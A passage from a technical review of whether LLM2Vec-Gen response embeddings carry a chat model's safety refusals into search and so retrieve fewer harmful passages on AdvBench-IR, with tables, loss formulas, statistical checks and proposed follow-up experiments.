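*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that the effects of safety training are concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, which partly explains why the start of the model's turn matters so much. An answer that begins with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. When Guo and colleagues made two fine-tuned versions of Llama begin their answers with a fixed apology, harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other, which had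 received more safety training. They take this as further evidence that the knowledge needed for refusing survived. The evidence is weak, because a model with no safety training might also continue an apology with a refusal, simply because refusals often follow apologies in ordinary text.

Work from 2026 still treats this shallowness as typical of standard safety training, but finds that other methods reach deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe answers at each of their first 128 tokens or so. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with a staged one, so even standard training had some influence well past the opening. Over all positions, the staged method's total suppression was about three times that of the standard method.

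If safety training is shallow, meaning that it mainly changes how an answer begins, its effects may be faint in an input embedding, which is computed from the query alone. A response embedding is more likely to show them, because an answer that opens with a refusal normally continues as one, and this changes the whole text that the vector represents. LLM2Vec-Gen's compression tokens, which are added to hold the content of the answer, also come after the query, roughly where the answer would begin.

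A vector that did represent a refusal might lose some detail about the request. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues compared the directions for different categories of harm. The refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. Refusals of very different requests therefore have similar representations inside the model. If the same is true of the embeddings, harmful queries on different subjects would move closer together, making it harder to retrieve the passage that matches each one.

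### Reasoning skill as a parallel case

Models learn to refuse late in their training, which is also when developers often improve their reasoning by rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Chan and colleagues tested whether this reasoning training makes a model a better starting point for an embedder. They compared pairs of models that differed only in this training, converting both models in each pair into embedders with the same data, contrastive loss and settings. Each figure below is the score of the embedder with the extra training minus the score of the other embedder in the pair, averaged over three runs.

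| Starting model | Extra training | MTEB, multilingual | MTEB, code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | checkable rewards | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | checkable rewards | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | checkable rewards | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | checkable rewards | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | example answers | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

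Training with checkable rewards made almost no difference, even on BRIGHT, which tests searches that require reasoning. Chan and colleagues call the scores statistically identical, which slightly overstates the result, since the gain of 0.67 on code, for example, is many times larger than the variation between runs. But the gains are tiny and inconsistent across models. Two of the four pairs started from models that could already reason (the DeepSeek model and Qwen3-4B), so they test only the effect of further training.

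The hidden states may explain why the embedders end up so similar. In the DeepSeek pair, a 0-to-1 measure of how closely the two models' individual features correspond rose from 0.16 before the conversion to 0.86 after it. Most of the change happened in the first 200 of about 780 training steps. Contrastive training largely removed this difference between the models, but not every difference. Chan and colleagues also measured how much each token's ten nearest neighbours overlapped between the two models, where 1 means identical sets. The overlap was 0.48 before conversion and 0.47 after.

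This is only weak evidence that contrastive training would also wipe out refusals. A reasoning model relies heavily on writing out intermediate steps, and an embedder doesn't write any, so the reasoning skill may never have helped it much. *Refine Thought* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that embedders such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B do retain some reasoning ability from their initial training to predict text.

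The last row of the table is closer to the case of refusals, because safety training also often uses example answers. The embedder built on the chat model scored 12 points lower on multilingual tasks than the one built on the base model, so contrastive training doesn't always erase what a model learned late in training. Because the base model and its chat version were converted identically, this pair is nearly the matched comparison that the AdvBench-IR results lack. Chan and colleagues didn't test either embedder on harmful queries. Such a test should start by measuring how often the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B refuses in conversation, because a model this small may not refuse reliably even there.

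## How a frozen model is trained to embed its own answer

LLM2Vec-Gen leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and takes the vector from the place where the answer would begin. This is one remedy if converting a chat model damages its refusals, or if the vector would otherwise come from a point in the text before the refusal appears. BehnamGhader and colleagues released LLM2Vec-Gen in March 2026, and the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) accepted a later version. The method borrows from several older ways of embedding an answer, most of which either generate text for every query or change the backbone.

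### Earlier ways to embed an answer

HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, needs no training. A language model writes a document that answers the query, and an ordinary embedder turns that document into the search vector. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, used InstructGPT as the writer and Contriever as the embedder. The document can contain false details, because it only has to resemble the real documents that answer the query. The researchers sampled several documents per query and averaged their vectors, optionally together with the query's own:

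$$\hat v_q=\frac{1}{N+1}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N}f(\hat d_k)+f(q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the query, $\hat d_1,\ldots,\hat d_N$ are the written documents and $f$ is the embedder. If the writer refuses, its refusal replaces a document. The optional term $f(q)$ adds some of the harmful request back into the vector.

On a 2019 set of web searches, HyDE raised a ranking score from 44.5 out of 100 for Contriever alone to 61.3. The score was only 48.9 when a much smaller model wrote the documents. HyDE is also slower, because the model has to write whole documents before the search can start, and it doesn't help everywhere. When BehnamGhader and colleagues ran it with Qwen-3-8B, it scored 15.9 on MTEB retrieval, far below the 42.7 of an LLM2Vec embedder with the same backbone. Their prompt may partly explain the low score, because they instructed the model to retrieve the top document and print it verbatim,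 not to answer the query.

*Answer is All You Need* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces InBedder, which treats an instruction as a question about a text. It embeds the text without writing out an answer, using the hidden state from which the model would predict the answer's first word. With the instruction "Do they love animals?", the sentences "I love cats" and "I love dogs" get similar vectors, because the answer to both is yes. With "What animals do they love?", their vectors are less similar. Embedding a text this way takes a single pass through the model, but the model first needs a lot of training. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 200,000 sets of a passage, a question and an answer, and shortened the answers to about three words on average.

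InBedder isn't a promising way to preserve refusals, even though it takes its vector from roughly the position where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal in chat models. Peng and colleagues built their Llama version on the base model rather than the chat model, so it had little safety training to begin with. Training a chat model to give a short answer to every question would also resemble the fine-tuning on harmless data that weakened refusals in other studies.

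*Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces GIRCSE, an embedder that generates up to 20 "soft tokens" one after another before it produces a vector. Each soft token is an average of the vectors of all the words in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each, whereas a normal generation step picks one word. The embedding is the average of the hidden states at the soft tokens. GIRCSE needs labelled data, here 200,000 examples that include near-miss passages, and it trains the backbone through LoRA. Each soft token adds a step per query, but reusing earlier computations keeps the total computation within about 1.1 times that of a standard embedder.

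Only a contrastive loss shapes the soft tokens. They have no target text, so they needn't correspond to anything the model would say in a chat, including a refusal. *Following the Autoregressive Nature of LLM Embeddings via Compression and Alignment* (2025) compresses a text and an instruction into a few vectors, from which a frozen decoder must generate a target text, the most relevant document. LLM2Vec-Gen uses a similar loss, but its target is the model's own reply.

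| Method | Source of the query's vector | Training data | Backbone | Work per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyDE | embeddings of written answers | none | unchanged | writes several documents |
| InBedder | hidden state before the first word of the answer | about 200,000 question-answer examples | fine-tuned | one pass |
| GIRCSE | hidden states of soft tokens | 200,000 labelled examples | trained through LoRA | one pass plus up to 20 steps |
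| LLM2Vec-Gen | hidden states of added tokens | 160,000 requests without labels | frozen | one pass |

Two other embedders from 2026 also add tokens to the query, but these tokens hold reasoning about what the query is looking for, not a reply that could be a refusal. *LaSER* (2026) generates a series of "latent thinking tokens", and *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) appends a fixed number of reasoning tokens and processes them in one pass. *One Model Is Enough* (Jiang, 2026) uses a small added layer to convert an AI agent's hidden states into a search vector, and keeps 97% of the baseline's retrieval quality. That vector replaces the search query the agent would otherwise write, so it doesn't represent an answer either. LLM2Vec-Gen seems to be the only response embedder from 2026 with published results on harmful queries.

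### Requests, answers and target vectors

LLM2Vec-Gen is trained on 160,000 single-turn requests from Tulu, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. BehnamGhader and colleagues replace Tulu's answers with ones the backbone generates, cut off at 512 tokens.

Tulu and Qwen-3-8B can answer the same request very differently. When asked for a short video tutorial on making French toast, Tulu begins with an apology that a text-based model can't create videos, while Qwen-3-8B writes a script for the video. An embedder trained on Tulu's answer would learn to associate the request partly with an apology, while one trained on Qwen-3-8B's answer would associate it with a cooking script.

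Some of the backbone's answers are refusals. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, replies to the request for a monologue on forced retirement with a one-line refusal. The researchers' sample of training answers, mostly from Qwen-3-8B, also includes refusals about hacking a bank and making methamphetamine. They don't report how many refusals the training data contain, which could matter because the added parts need enough examples to learn to represent refusals reliably.

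An existing embedder, the embedding teacher, then turns each answer into a target vector. The teacher is an LLM2Vec embedder that the researchers built from the same backbone without labelled pairs. LLM2Vec embedders are good at finding harmful passages, and this one would place a request for a fraud tutorial close to fraud tutorials. It can still help train a safer embedder because it receives only the answers, never the requests. When an answer is a refusal, the teacher only has to represent what the refusal says.

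The researchers chose a teacher that had not been trained on labelled data because they wanted vectors that reflect the content of a text. Labelled training teaches an embedder which passages are relevant to the same query, so the embedder may give two such passages nearly the same vector even when their content differs.

### From the request to a vector

LLM2Vec-Gen appends 20 new tokens to each request. These tokens don't stand for words, and each has its own trainable vector. The first ten, called thought tokens, give the model room for intermediate computation. The last ten are compression tokens, whose final-layer hidden states must hold the content of the answer.

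Two small projection layers process these hidden states. The first converts them into ten vectors that the backbone can take as input in place of word vectors. The second converts those ten vectors to the format of the teacher's embeddings, and their average is the finished embedding. With $q$ for the request, $t$ for thought tokens and $c$ for compression tokens, the whole computation is

$$h^1,\ldots,h^{10}=\mathrm{LLM}(q,\,t_1,\ldots,t_{10},\,c_1,\ldots,c_{10})$$

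$$p^k=\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{recon}}(h^k),\qquad \hat e=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{align}}(p^k)$$

where $h^k$ is the hidden state of the $k$-th compression token, $p^k$ is the output of the first projection layer, and $\hat e$ is the embedding.

Training changes only the 20 added token vectors and the two projection layers. The error signal passes back through the backbone to reach the tokens, but the backbone itself stays frozen. For Qwen-3-4B, the trained parts have 13 million parameters, about 0.3% of the model's size. Nearly all of these are in the projection layers, since the 20 token vectors have 2,560 coordinates each, the same as the model's hidden states, or about 51,000 numbers in total. Training can therefore do little to steer the backbone's computation compared with how much it can change the way the results are interpreted.

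### The two losses

The alignment loss is the squared distance between the new embedding and the teacher's embedding of the answer:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\|e-\hat e\|^2$$

Here $e$ is the teacher's vector for the answer, and $\hat e$ is the embedding that LLM2Vec-Gen computes from the request alone. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, so it is zero only if the two vectors are identical. For vectors of length 1, it equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

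Unlike a contrastive loss, this loss doesn't push the vectors of different requests apart. It still has no term for harm, so if the backbone complied with a harmful request, the target is the harmful answer.

The reconstruction loss tests whether the backbone could write the answer from the ten vectors $p^1,\ldots,p^{10}$ without seeing the request:

$$L_{\text{recon}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{|r|}\log P_{\text{LLM}}(r_j\mid p^1,\ldots,p^{10},\,r_{<j})$$

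Here $r$ is the answer, $|r|$ is its length in tokens, $r_j$ is its $j$-th token and $r_{<j}$ is all the tokens before $r_j$. $P_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the frozen backbone assigns to the correct next token, given the ten vectors and the answer so far. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if its probability is 0.1.

The backbone gets the correct earlier tokens at every step, so the ten vectors matter most where the next token is hard to predict from those tokens. In a refusal, this probably happens at the opening words and the words that name the subject. Once an answer has started with an apology, a chat model can predict much of the rest without the vectors.

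Training minimises the sum of the two losses. BehnamGhader and colleagues point out that with the reconstruction loss alone, the ten vectors could simply encode the request. The backbone could then answer the request a second time and reconstruct its reply quite well, but the vectors would embed the input rather than the answer. The alignment loss makes this much harder because a single projection layer has to turn the ten vectors into the teacher's embedding of the answer, and one layer is unlikely to compute an answer from a request.

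The researchers trained versions of Qwen-3-4B with parts of the method removed or changed, and tested them on ten MTEB tasks, none of which concerns harmful queries.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 62.4 |
| Alignment loss only | 62.1 |
| Reconstruction loss only | 41.8 |
| 20 compression tokens, no thought tokens | 62.0 |
| 1 compression token, 19 thought tokens | 61.9 |
| Answers from Gemini-3-flash | 61.3 |
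| Teacher built from Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 |

The alignment loss accounts for nearly all of the performance on ordinary embedding tasks. Reconstruction adds 0.3 points, and its main use is to let the backbone turn the ten vectors back into readable text. The number and type of added tokens also have little effect on the score. Removing the thought tokens lowers it by 0.4 points. That difference between single scores on ten tasks is weak evidence that the tokens help, though the researchers interpret it that way.

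### Cost and everyday use

Training goes through the 160,000 requests once, in 5,000 batches of 32. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about three and a half hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. Someone also has to train the teacher beforehand, and the backbone has to write 160,000 answers.

To embed a query, the finished embedder appends the 20 tokens, runs the backbone once, applies the two projection layers and averages the result, without generating any text. It embeds passages the same way but with a different instruction. For AdvBench-IR, the researchers put "Generate a relevant document that answers this query" in front of each query. In front of passages, they generally put "Summarize the following passage", so a passage's vector represents the summary that the model would write. In an example on BehnamGhader and colleagues' project web page, a question about polar bears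 has a similarity of 0.875 with a passage about polar bears and 0.118 with one about a Windows tool for freeing disk space.

These instructions could affect safety. A chat model may refuse a request in one wording and comply with it in another, so the instruction in front of a harmful query can affect whether the query's vector represents a refusal. The instruction for passages matters too, because if the model would also refuse to summarise a harmful passage, the passage's vector would represent a refusal and might end up close to the vector of the refused query. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. Asking the backbone to summarise the AdvBench-IR passages and counting its refusals would give a rough estimate.

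### What freezing protects

Freezing leaves the chat model and its refusals unchanged, so an operator can use one copy of the model for both chat and embedding.

Freezing also helps the embedder, because contrastive training can't damage the model's refusals before the embedder draws on them. The weights don't change, and in a model with causal attention, the added tokens can't influence the hidden states of the request that comes before them. The added tokens can therefore still use any sign of harm or of a coming refusal that the chat model computes from the request.

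Freezing the backbone seems to reduce ordinary performance only slightly. When BehnamGhader and colleagues also trained the backbone through LoRA, Qwen-3-4B's average on the ten MTEB tasks rose from 62.4 to 63.0. With a larger LoRA, it was 62.3.

But the added tokens and projection layers can strengthen a signal from the frozen backbone or drop it, depending on what they learn from the training answers. Those answers can come from another model. Qwen-3-4B scored only 1.1 points lower when trained with answers from Google's Gemini-3-flash than with its own. This suggests that a frozen model can learn to embed another model's answers almost as well as its own, at least on harmless tasks. If the other model were more compliant, the embedder might place a harmful request near a helpful answer even though its own backbone would refuse.

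The teacher matters just as much, because it determines where a refusal lies relative to other texts. In the abstract of the COLM version, BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that contrastive training moves texts into a new space and discards the meaning of the model's output, whereas LLM2Vec-Gen produces embeddings directly in the model's output space. This describes the ten vectors $p^1,\ldots,p^{10}$ better than the final embedding used for search, because the alignment loss pulls that embedding towards the vectors of a teacher that was itself trained contrastively. If the teacher places a refusal about fraud close to fraud tutorials because they share a subject, an embedder that imitates it perfectly will do the same.

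BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that their embedder can inherit the teacher's limitations. A stronger teacher, trained on labelled pairs, raised the frozen Qwen-3-8B version's score on the full MTEB by about two points to 63.8, still below the teacher's own 65.7. The embedder scored slightly higher than the teacher, at 66.0, only with LoRA training and additional labelled pairs. The researchers also propose replacing the separate teacher with the frozen backbone, which would process its own answer with an instruction to summarise it. The average of its hidden states would be the target. They present this as an open question and report no results.

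### A worked example with three coordinates

We can add a third coordinate to the earlier fraud example to see how much of a refusal an embedding has to capture to change a search. Suppose the three coordinates measure how much a text is about fraud, how much it gives instructions, and how much it refuses or warns. (The coordinates of real embeddings don't have such neat meanings.) A request for a fraud tutorial is at (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the backbone's refusal is at (0.6, 0, 0.8).

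All vectors in the example have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For the request and a fraud guide at (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the request | Similarity to the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud guide | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Fraud guide with legal warnings | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.86 | 0.74 |
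| Legal-advice page | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.96 |

An input embedder that uses the request's vector ranks the plain fraud guide first, while a response embedder that uses the refusal's vector ranks the legal-advice page first, even though the refusal is still largely about fraud. The guide with warnings is much closer to the refusal than the plain guide is. AdvBench-IR has few passages with such warnings, so the test may overstate how well refusal vectors work on real web pages.

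A trained embedder won't reproduce the refusal's vector exactly. Suppose it produces a mixture, with a share $w$ of the refusal and $1-w$ of the request. The legal-advice page overtakes the plain guide when

$$0.64(1-w)+0.96w>0.96(1-w)+0.36w$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 0.35. In this example, an embedder that captures only half of the refusal still reverses the order. HyDE would produce the same half-and-half mixture if it averaged one written refusal with the query's own vector. The similarities would then be 0.93 for the legal-advice page and 0.77 for the plain guide.

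As in the two-coordinate version, the order changes only because the collection contains a harmless page on the same subject. The plain guide would stay out of the top five results only if at least five other passages had a similarity above 0.36. Wikipedia may well have that many on fraud and the law, but a small collection of technical manuals probably wouldn't. A similarity cut-off could help the operator more there. If the operator discarded every result below 0.5, a search with the request's vector would still return the guide, while a search with the refusal's vector would return nothing.

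## Controlled comparisons of response and input embeddings

In the three-coordinate example, half a refusal was enough to move the fraud guide out of first place in the results. Real response embeddings have a smaller effect. BehnamGhader and colleagues tested LLM2Vec-Gen and its embedding teacher on AdvBench-IR. With the largest backbone, the share of harmful queries with a matching passage in the top five was 54.2% for the teacher and 45.0% for LLM2Vec-Gen. This comparison is much fairer than the one between the six retrievers of 2025, because the two embedders in each pair come from the same Qwen-3 model. But whether the vector represents the request or the answer is not the only difference between them, so refusals may not account for the whole drop.

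### The drop at four model sizes

The table shows top-5 accuracy in per cent, followed in brackets by the number of successful queries out of 520, calculated from the percentages. The input embedders are the teachers. The last column comes from the first version of the paper, released in March 2026.

| Qwen-3 backbone | Input embedder | Response embedder, revised | Response embedder, March |
|---|---|---|---|
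| 0.6B | 31.5 (164) | 25.2 (131) | 31.0 (161) |
| 1.7B | 46.7 (243) | 36.2 (188) | 26.5 (138) |
| 4B | 50.8 (264) | 42.5 (221) | 34.8 (181) |
| 8B | 54.2 (282) | 45.0 (234) | 44.4 (231) |

In the revised version, every response embedder found matching harmful passages for fewer queries than its teacher did. The net difference was 33 queries for the smallest model, then 55, 43 and 48 for the larger ones. In the abstract, BehnamGhader and colleagues claim a reduction of up to 22.6%, which is the relative reduction for the 1.7B model. The absolute reduction is 10.5 percentage points.

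Harmful retrieval still rises with backbone size, almost as steeply as it does for the teachers. The 8B response embedder found a matching passage for 70 more queries than the 0.6B input embedder. An operator who switched to both response embeddings and a bigger model could therefore increase harmful retrieval.

BehnamGhader and colleagues also built LLM2Vec-Gen versions of Llama and Qwen-2.5 models, but they report AdvBench-IR results only for Qwen-3. Llama-3.1-8B would be useful to test because it declined to write the monologue on forced retirement that Qwen-3-8B wrote. If refusals cause the drop, a backbone that refuses more should show a larger drop.

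### Why the scores changed after March

The largest relative reduction was 43.2% in the March version and 22.6% in the revised version, both for the 1.7B model. The teachers' scores are the same in both versions, so the test probably didn't change.

BehnamGhader and colleagues don't explain why the safety scores changed. One known difference is that the revised embedder has no thought tokens, only the ten compression tokens, but their March test without thought tokens covered only ordinary embedding tasks.

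The thought tokens may have let the model work out that it would refuse. The middle two sizes fit this explanation, because harmful retrieval rose by 50 queries at 1.7B and 40 at 4B when the tokens were removed. The other two sizes don't fit, because it fell by 30 queries at 0.6B and rose by only 3 at 8B. Training the same design twice could also produce differences this large. One published score per model and version is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

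The revised scores look more consistent across model sizes, with response embeddings giving a relative reduction of between 16% and 23% at every size and no clear trend. In the March scores, the 0.6B model gained almost nothing from response embeddings, and above 1.7B the reduction shrank with each increase in size, from 43% to 31% to 18%. Extrapolating from those figures might have led someone to expect no benefit in larger models.

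### How much could be chance

Even a perfectly repeatable embedder would get a somewhat different score on a different set of harmful queries. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ queries, the typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 520 queries and a rate near 50%, the standard error of each rate is about 2.2 percentage points. If the errors of the two 8B embedders are independent, the standard error of the difference between their rates is $\sqrt{2.2^2+2.2^2}$, or about 3.1 points. The observed difference of 9.2 points is roughly three times that, and chance alone would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time. By the same calculation, the difference is 2.3 standard errors for the 0.6B model, 3.5 for 1.7B and 2.7 for 4B.

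Treating the errors as independent is probably too cautious in one respect, because both embedders received the same queries and probably found many of the same ones easy. The uncertainty in the difference then depends on how many queries changed from success to failure (losses) and how many changed from failure to success (gains). Independent results would imply about 155 losses and 107 gains for the 8B model. If there were instead 98 losses and 50 gains, the net difference would still be 48 queries, but that would be about four standard errors. BehnamGhader and colleagues don't report these counts.

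The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates and its 520 queries carry less information than 520 unrelated ones would. If they were only as informative as 260 unrelated queries, the 8B difference would shrink to about two standard errors.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs, which is a concern for any comparison of single models and especially for this one. The 1.7B response embedder's score changed by 50 queries between the two versions of the paper, almost as much as the 55-query effect of response embedding in the revised version. If scores varied that much between training runs, a single pair of models would provide very little evidence of an effect. The response embedder's lower score at all four sizes in both versions is better evidence, though the 0.6B difference in the March version was only three queries.

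### Does LLM2Vec-Gen just search worse?

The drop counts as a safety effect only if ordinary retrieval performance does not fall similarly. The retrieval tasks in the revised version of MTEB provide a rough check for three of the four model sizes.

| Qwen-3 backbone | MTEB retrieval, input | MTEB retrieval, response | Relative change | AdvBench-IR, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 34.9 | 38.3 | +9.7% | −10.5 |
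| 4B | 41.1 | 39.8 | −3.1% | −8.3 |
| 8B | 42.7 | 43.3 | +1.4% | −9.2 |

At 1.7B and 8B, the response embedder is better than the input embedder at ordinary retrieval but still finds fewer harmful passages. At 4B, it is 1.3 points worse at ordinary retrieval. Among the three teachers, each extra point on MTEB retrieval goes with roughly 0.9 extra points on AdvBench-IR. By that estimate, weaker general retrieval would account for about one point of the 4B model's 8.3-point drop on AdvBench-IR, though three models are hardly enough to fit a line.

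The 8B response embedder retrieves about as many harmful passages as the 1.7B input embedder (234 versus 243), but it scores higher on ordinary retrieval (43.3 versus 34.9).

This is good evidence against a general loss of search ability, but it doesn't exclude a narrower loss that affects AdvBench-IR. BehnamGhader and colleagues wrote instructions to suit each MTEB dataset. For a set of financial questions, for example, they told the model to generate a detailed reply and output nothing else. For AdvBench-IR, they used a generic request for a relevant document. A response embedder relies on its instruction to determine what kind of answer to represent, so it might do worse with a generic instruction even on harmless queries.

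AdvBench-IR also requires an embedder to pick one passage out of many similar ones, and response embeddings may be poor at this. In the March version, BehnamGhader and colleagues looked at questions that require combining several facts. One asked which streaming service carried a television series based on the film *Snatch*. The 4B model's embedding decoded into text about a BBC adaptation of *Sweeney Todd*, which matches the general subject (a British screen adaptation) but not the title. The researchers connect errors like this with weaker retrieval on such questions.

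The same kind of error on a harmful query would make an embedder look safer. If the embedder captured that a request was about hacking but not which system the user wanted to hack, it might return passages about hacking five other systems. AdvBench-IR would count that as a failure to find the matching passage.

The MTEB results outside retrieval are compatible with this. Response embedding raised the clustering scores by 18% to 23%, far more than it raised the retrieval scores. Clustering tests whether an embedder puts texts on the same subject together, which doesn't require telling individual texts apart. Wording shared by AdvBench-IR queries and passages could matter too, because an input embedding retains more of it than a response embedding does. BehnamGhader and colleagues add a caveat about lexical matching, meaning retrieval through shared words.

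### Whether the refusals crowd together

If LLM2Vec-Gen gave every refused request nearly the same vector, it would rarely find the right harmful passage, but only because the vectors would be too similar to distinguish the requests.

The AdvBench-IR score rules out the extreme case, in which the 8B response embedder gives all 520 queries identical vectors. Every query would then return the same five passages. Mistral wrote each passage for one query, so at most five queries (under 1%) could succeed, but 234 (45%) did.

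BehnamGhader and colleagues tested for a milder version of the problem by measuring the average similarity between items in a set. It was 0.377 for the refusals they decoded from the embeddings and 0.519 for the queries. The refusals were therefore more varied than the queries, which would be very unlikely if the embedder had reduced everything to one stock apology.

The result is reversed for the embeddings themselves, with an average similarity of 0.668 for the response embeddings and 0.613 for the input embeddings. This comparison is more relevant to retrieval because the search uses the embeddings, not the decoded text. The decoded text can also be more varied than the embeddings, since the language model adds plausible detail.

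How much crowding is that? For a large set of vectors of length 1 with average similarity $m$, the typical distance of a vector from the centre of the set is about $\sqrt{1-m}$. This gives

$$\sqrt{1-0.613}\approx 0.62,\qquad \sqrt{1-0.668}\approx 0.58$$

so the response embeddings are about 7% closer to their common centre. Similarities from different embedders are not strictly comparable, although the comparison is more reasonable here than usual because LLM2Vec-Gen learns to imitate its teacher's vectors. A 7% contraction seems too small to explain the whole drop in harmful retrieval. It could explain some of it, particularly for groups of near-identical queries, where a small loss of detail can be enough to change which passages come out on top.

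Zhao and colleagues found that refusals of different requests are similar inside a chat model, so some crowding would also be expected if the embeddings do represent refusals. The crowding is therefore not evidence against a refusal effect. However, it means that a score may drop either because the embedder returns harmless pages or because it returns harmful pages that answer a different request.

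### What the search returned instead

The 2026 results give only the share of queries with a matching passage in the top five, so it is unclear which of these happened. In the 2025 test by BehnamGhader and colleagues, when LLM2Vec missed the matching passage, it nearly always returned another harmful one. The 8B response embedder missed the matching passage on 286 queries. If it behaved like LLM2Vec, almost all of those searches still returned harmful text.

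This is more serious because it is unclear whether the 1,796 passages include benign ones. McGill NLP, the university's language-processing group, describes the released dataset on its project page as AdvBench extended with harmful documents. That makes it more likely that all 1,796 passages are harmful, but it doesn't establish which collection the researchers searched in 2026.

If the searches covered Wikipedia as well as the harmful passages, as in 2025, a refusal embedding could have retrieved an article on fraud law. The drop from 282 to 234 successes might then reflect searches that returned harmless text instead of harmful passages. If the searches covered only the 1,796 harmful passages, no search could have returned anything harmless. The drop would then mean that 48 more searches returned five wrong harmful passages, making the embedder less useful to a malicious user.

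A third possibility is that the collection contained 1,796 passages of both kinds. Most queries would then have had fewer matching passages to find than in 2025, and far fewer competing passages. These effects would push the absolute scores in opposite directions, making them hard to interpret. In all three cases, the comparison between teacher and response embedder would be fair as long as both searched the same collection. The cases differ in whether a lower score means safer results or only less accurate ones.

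The top-5 cut-off also matters for systems that pass more than five results to a chatbot. In the 2025 paper, BehnamGhader and colleagues gave Llama3-8B-Instruct up to ten passages that NV-Embed had retrieved for each harmful query. Llama Guard flagged 67% of the answers as harmful when the model received all ten. A passage that response embedding moves from third place to eighth counts as a safety success on AdvBench-IR, but it would still reach the chatbot in such a system.

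### Harmful requests in the training data

BehnamGhader and colleagues say the scores are lower because the embeddings inherit the backbone's safety training. The word "inherit" suggests that refusals carry over without being taught to the embedder. But some of the answers it was trained on are refusals, so the training requests almost certainly include harmful ones.

LLM2Vec-Gen was therefore trained on examples that paired a harmful request with the vector of a refusal as its target, while the teacher was trained only on single texts without answers. Part of the difference between the two might come from the refusal examples rather than from the switch to response embedding. The added tokens and projection layers could have learned, much as a small classifier would, to map requests with certain features to the region where refusals lie.

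This would still be a real transfer of safety training, though a less automatic one, because the refusals originate in the backbone, which wrote the training answers. An organisation that trained LLM2Vec-Gen on its own customers' questions, almost none of them harmful, might get an embedder that represents refusals badly. Removing the harmful requests from the training set with a classifier such as Llama Guard and then retraining would show how much of the drop remains. It would also help to check the training requests for AdvBench queries or close paraphrases of them.

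### Experiments that would isolate the refusals

The most important missing comparison is with a backbone that doesn't refuse. If refusals cause the drop, response embeddings from such a model should find harmful passages at least as often as the teacher does. If the score still fell, the cause would have to be something else about response embeddings, such as lost detail. A base model may not answer requests properly, so a better choice would be Qwen-3-8B further trained to comply with harmful requests, as Zhao and colleagues trained the chat models in their study. The nearest published experiment keeps the backbone and changes which model writes the training answers, and harmful retrieval depends heavily on that choice.

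Running harmless queries on the same collection would directly test whether lost detail explains the drop in success rate. Researchers could have Mistral write step-by-step guides for several hundred harmless requests, such as how to repair a bicycle, and mix them with the harmful passages. If response embedding also cut the success rate by nine points on these requests, there would be no safety effect to explain. If the rate fell by two points on harmless requests and nine on harmful ones, about seven points of the drop would be specific to harm.

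It would also help to know how often the backbone refuses the AdvBench queries when it receives them with the instruction used in the test. Without that number, the average says little about how well a refusal protects against harmful retrieval. Let $f$ be the share of queries that the backbone refuses and $r$ the success rate on those queries. If the embedder does as well as its teacher on the remaining queries, then for the 8B model

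$$45.0=54.2\,(1-f)+r f$$

where $r$ is in per cent. One solution is $f=0.17$ and $r\approx 0$, meaning that the backbone refuses about one query in six and a refusal always prevents the embedder from finding the passage. Another is $f=0.9$ and $r\approx 44$, meaning that the backbone nearly always refuses and a refusal hardly matters. In the first case, a backbone that refused more often would make the embedder much safer. In the second, it would make almost no difference. The researchers could tell these cases apart by having the backbone write out its 520 answers and scoring the refused and answered queries separately.

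The passages complicate the comparison further, because LLM2Vec-Gen also embeds them differently from its teacher, and a refusal to summarise a harmful passage could move its vector. Since LLM2Vec-Gen's vectors are meant to lie in the same space as its teacher's, one could search the teacher's passage vectors with LLM2Vec-Gen's query vectors, and the other way round. If only LLM2Vec-Gen's query vectors lowered the score, the explanation based on refused requests would look much stronger.

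These scores all come from the group that created both LLM2Vec-Gen and AdvBench-IR. Other researchers could repeat the basic comparison without training a model, because BehnamGhader and colleagues distribute a software package that loads a trained 8B version of LLM2Vec-Gen, and the teachers are public. Measuring how much the scores vary between training runs would take more work but is feasible. Each run of the 8B version takes three and a half hours on two processors, so five runs would take about 35 processor-hours if the existing teacher and training answers could be reused.

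## When embedding the answer makes harmful retrieval worse

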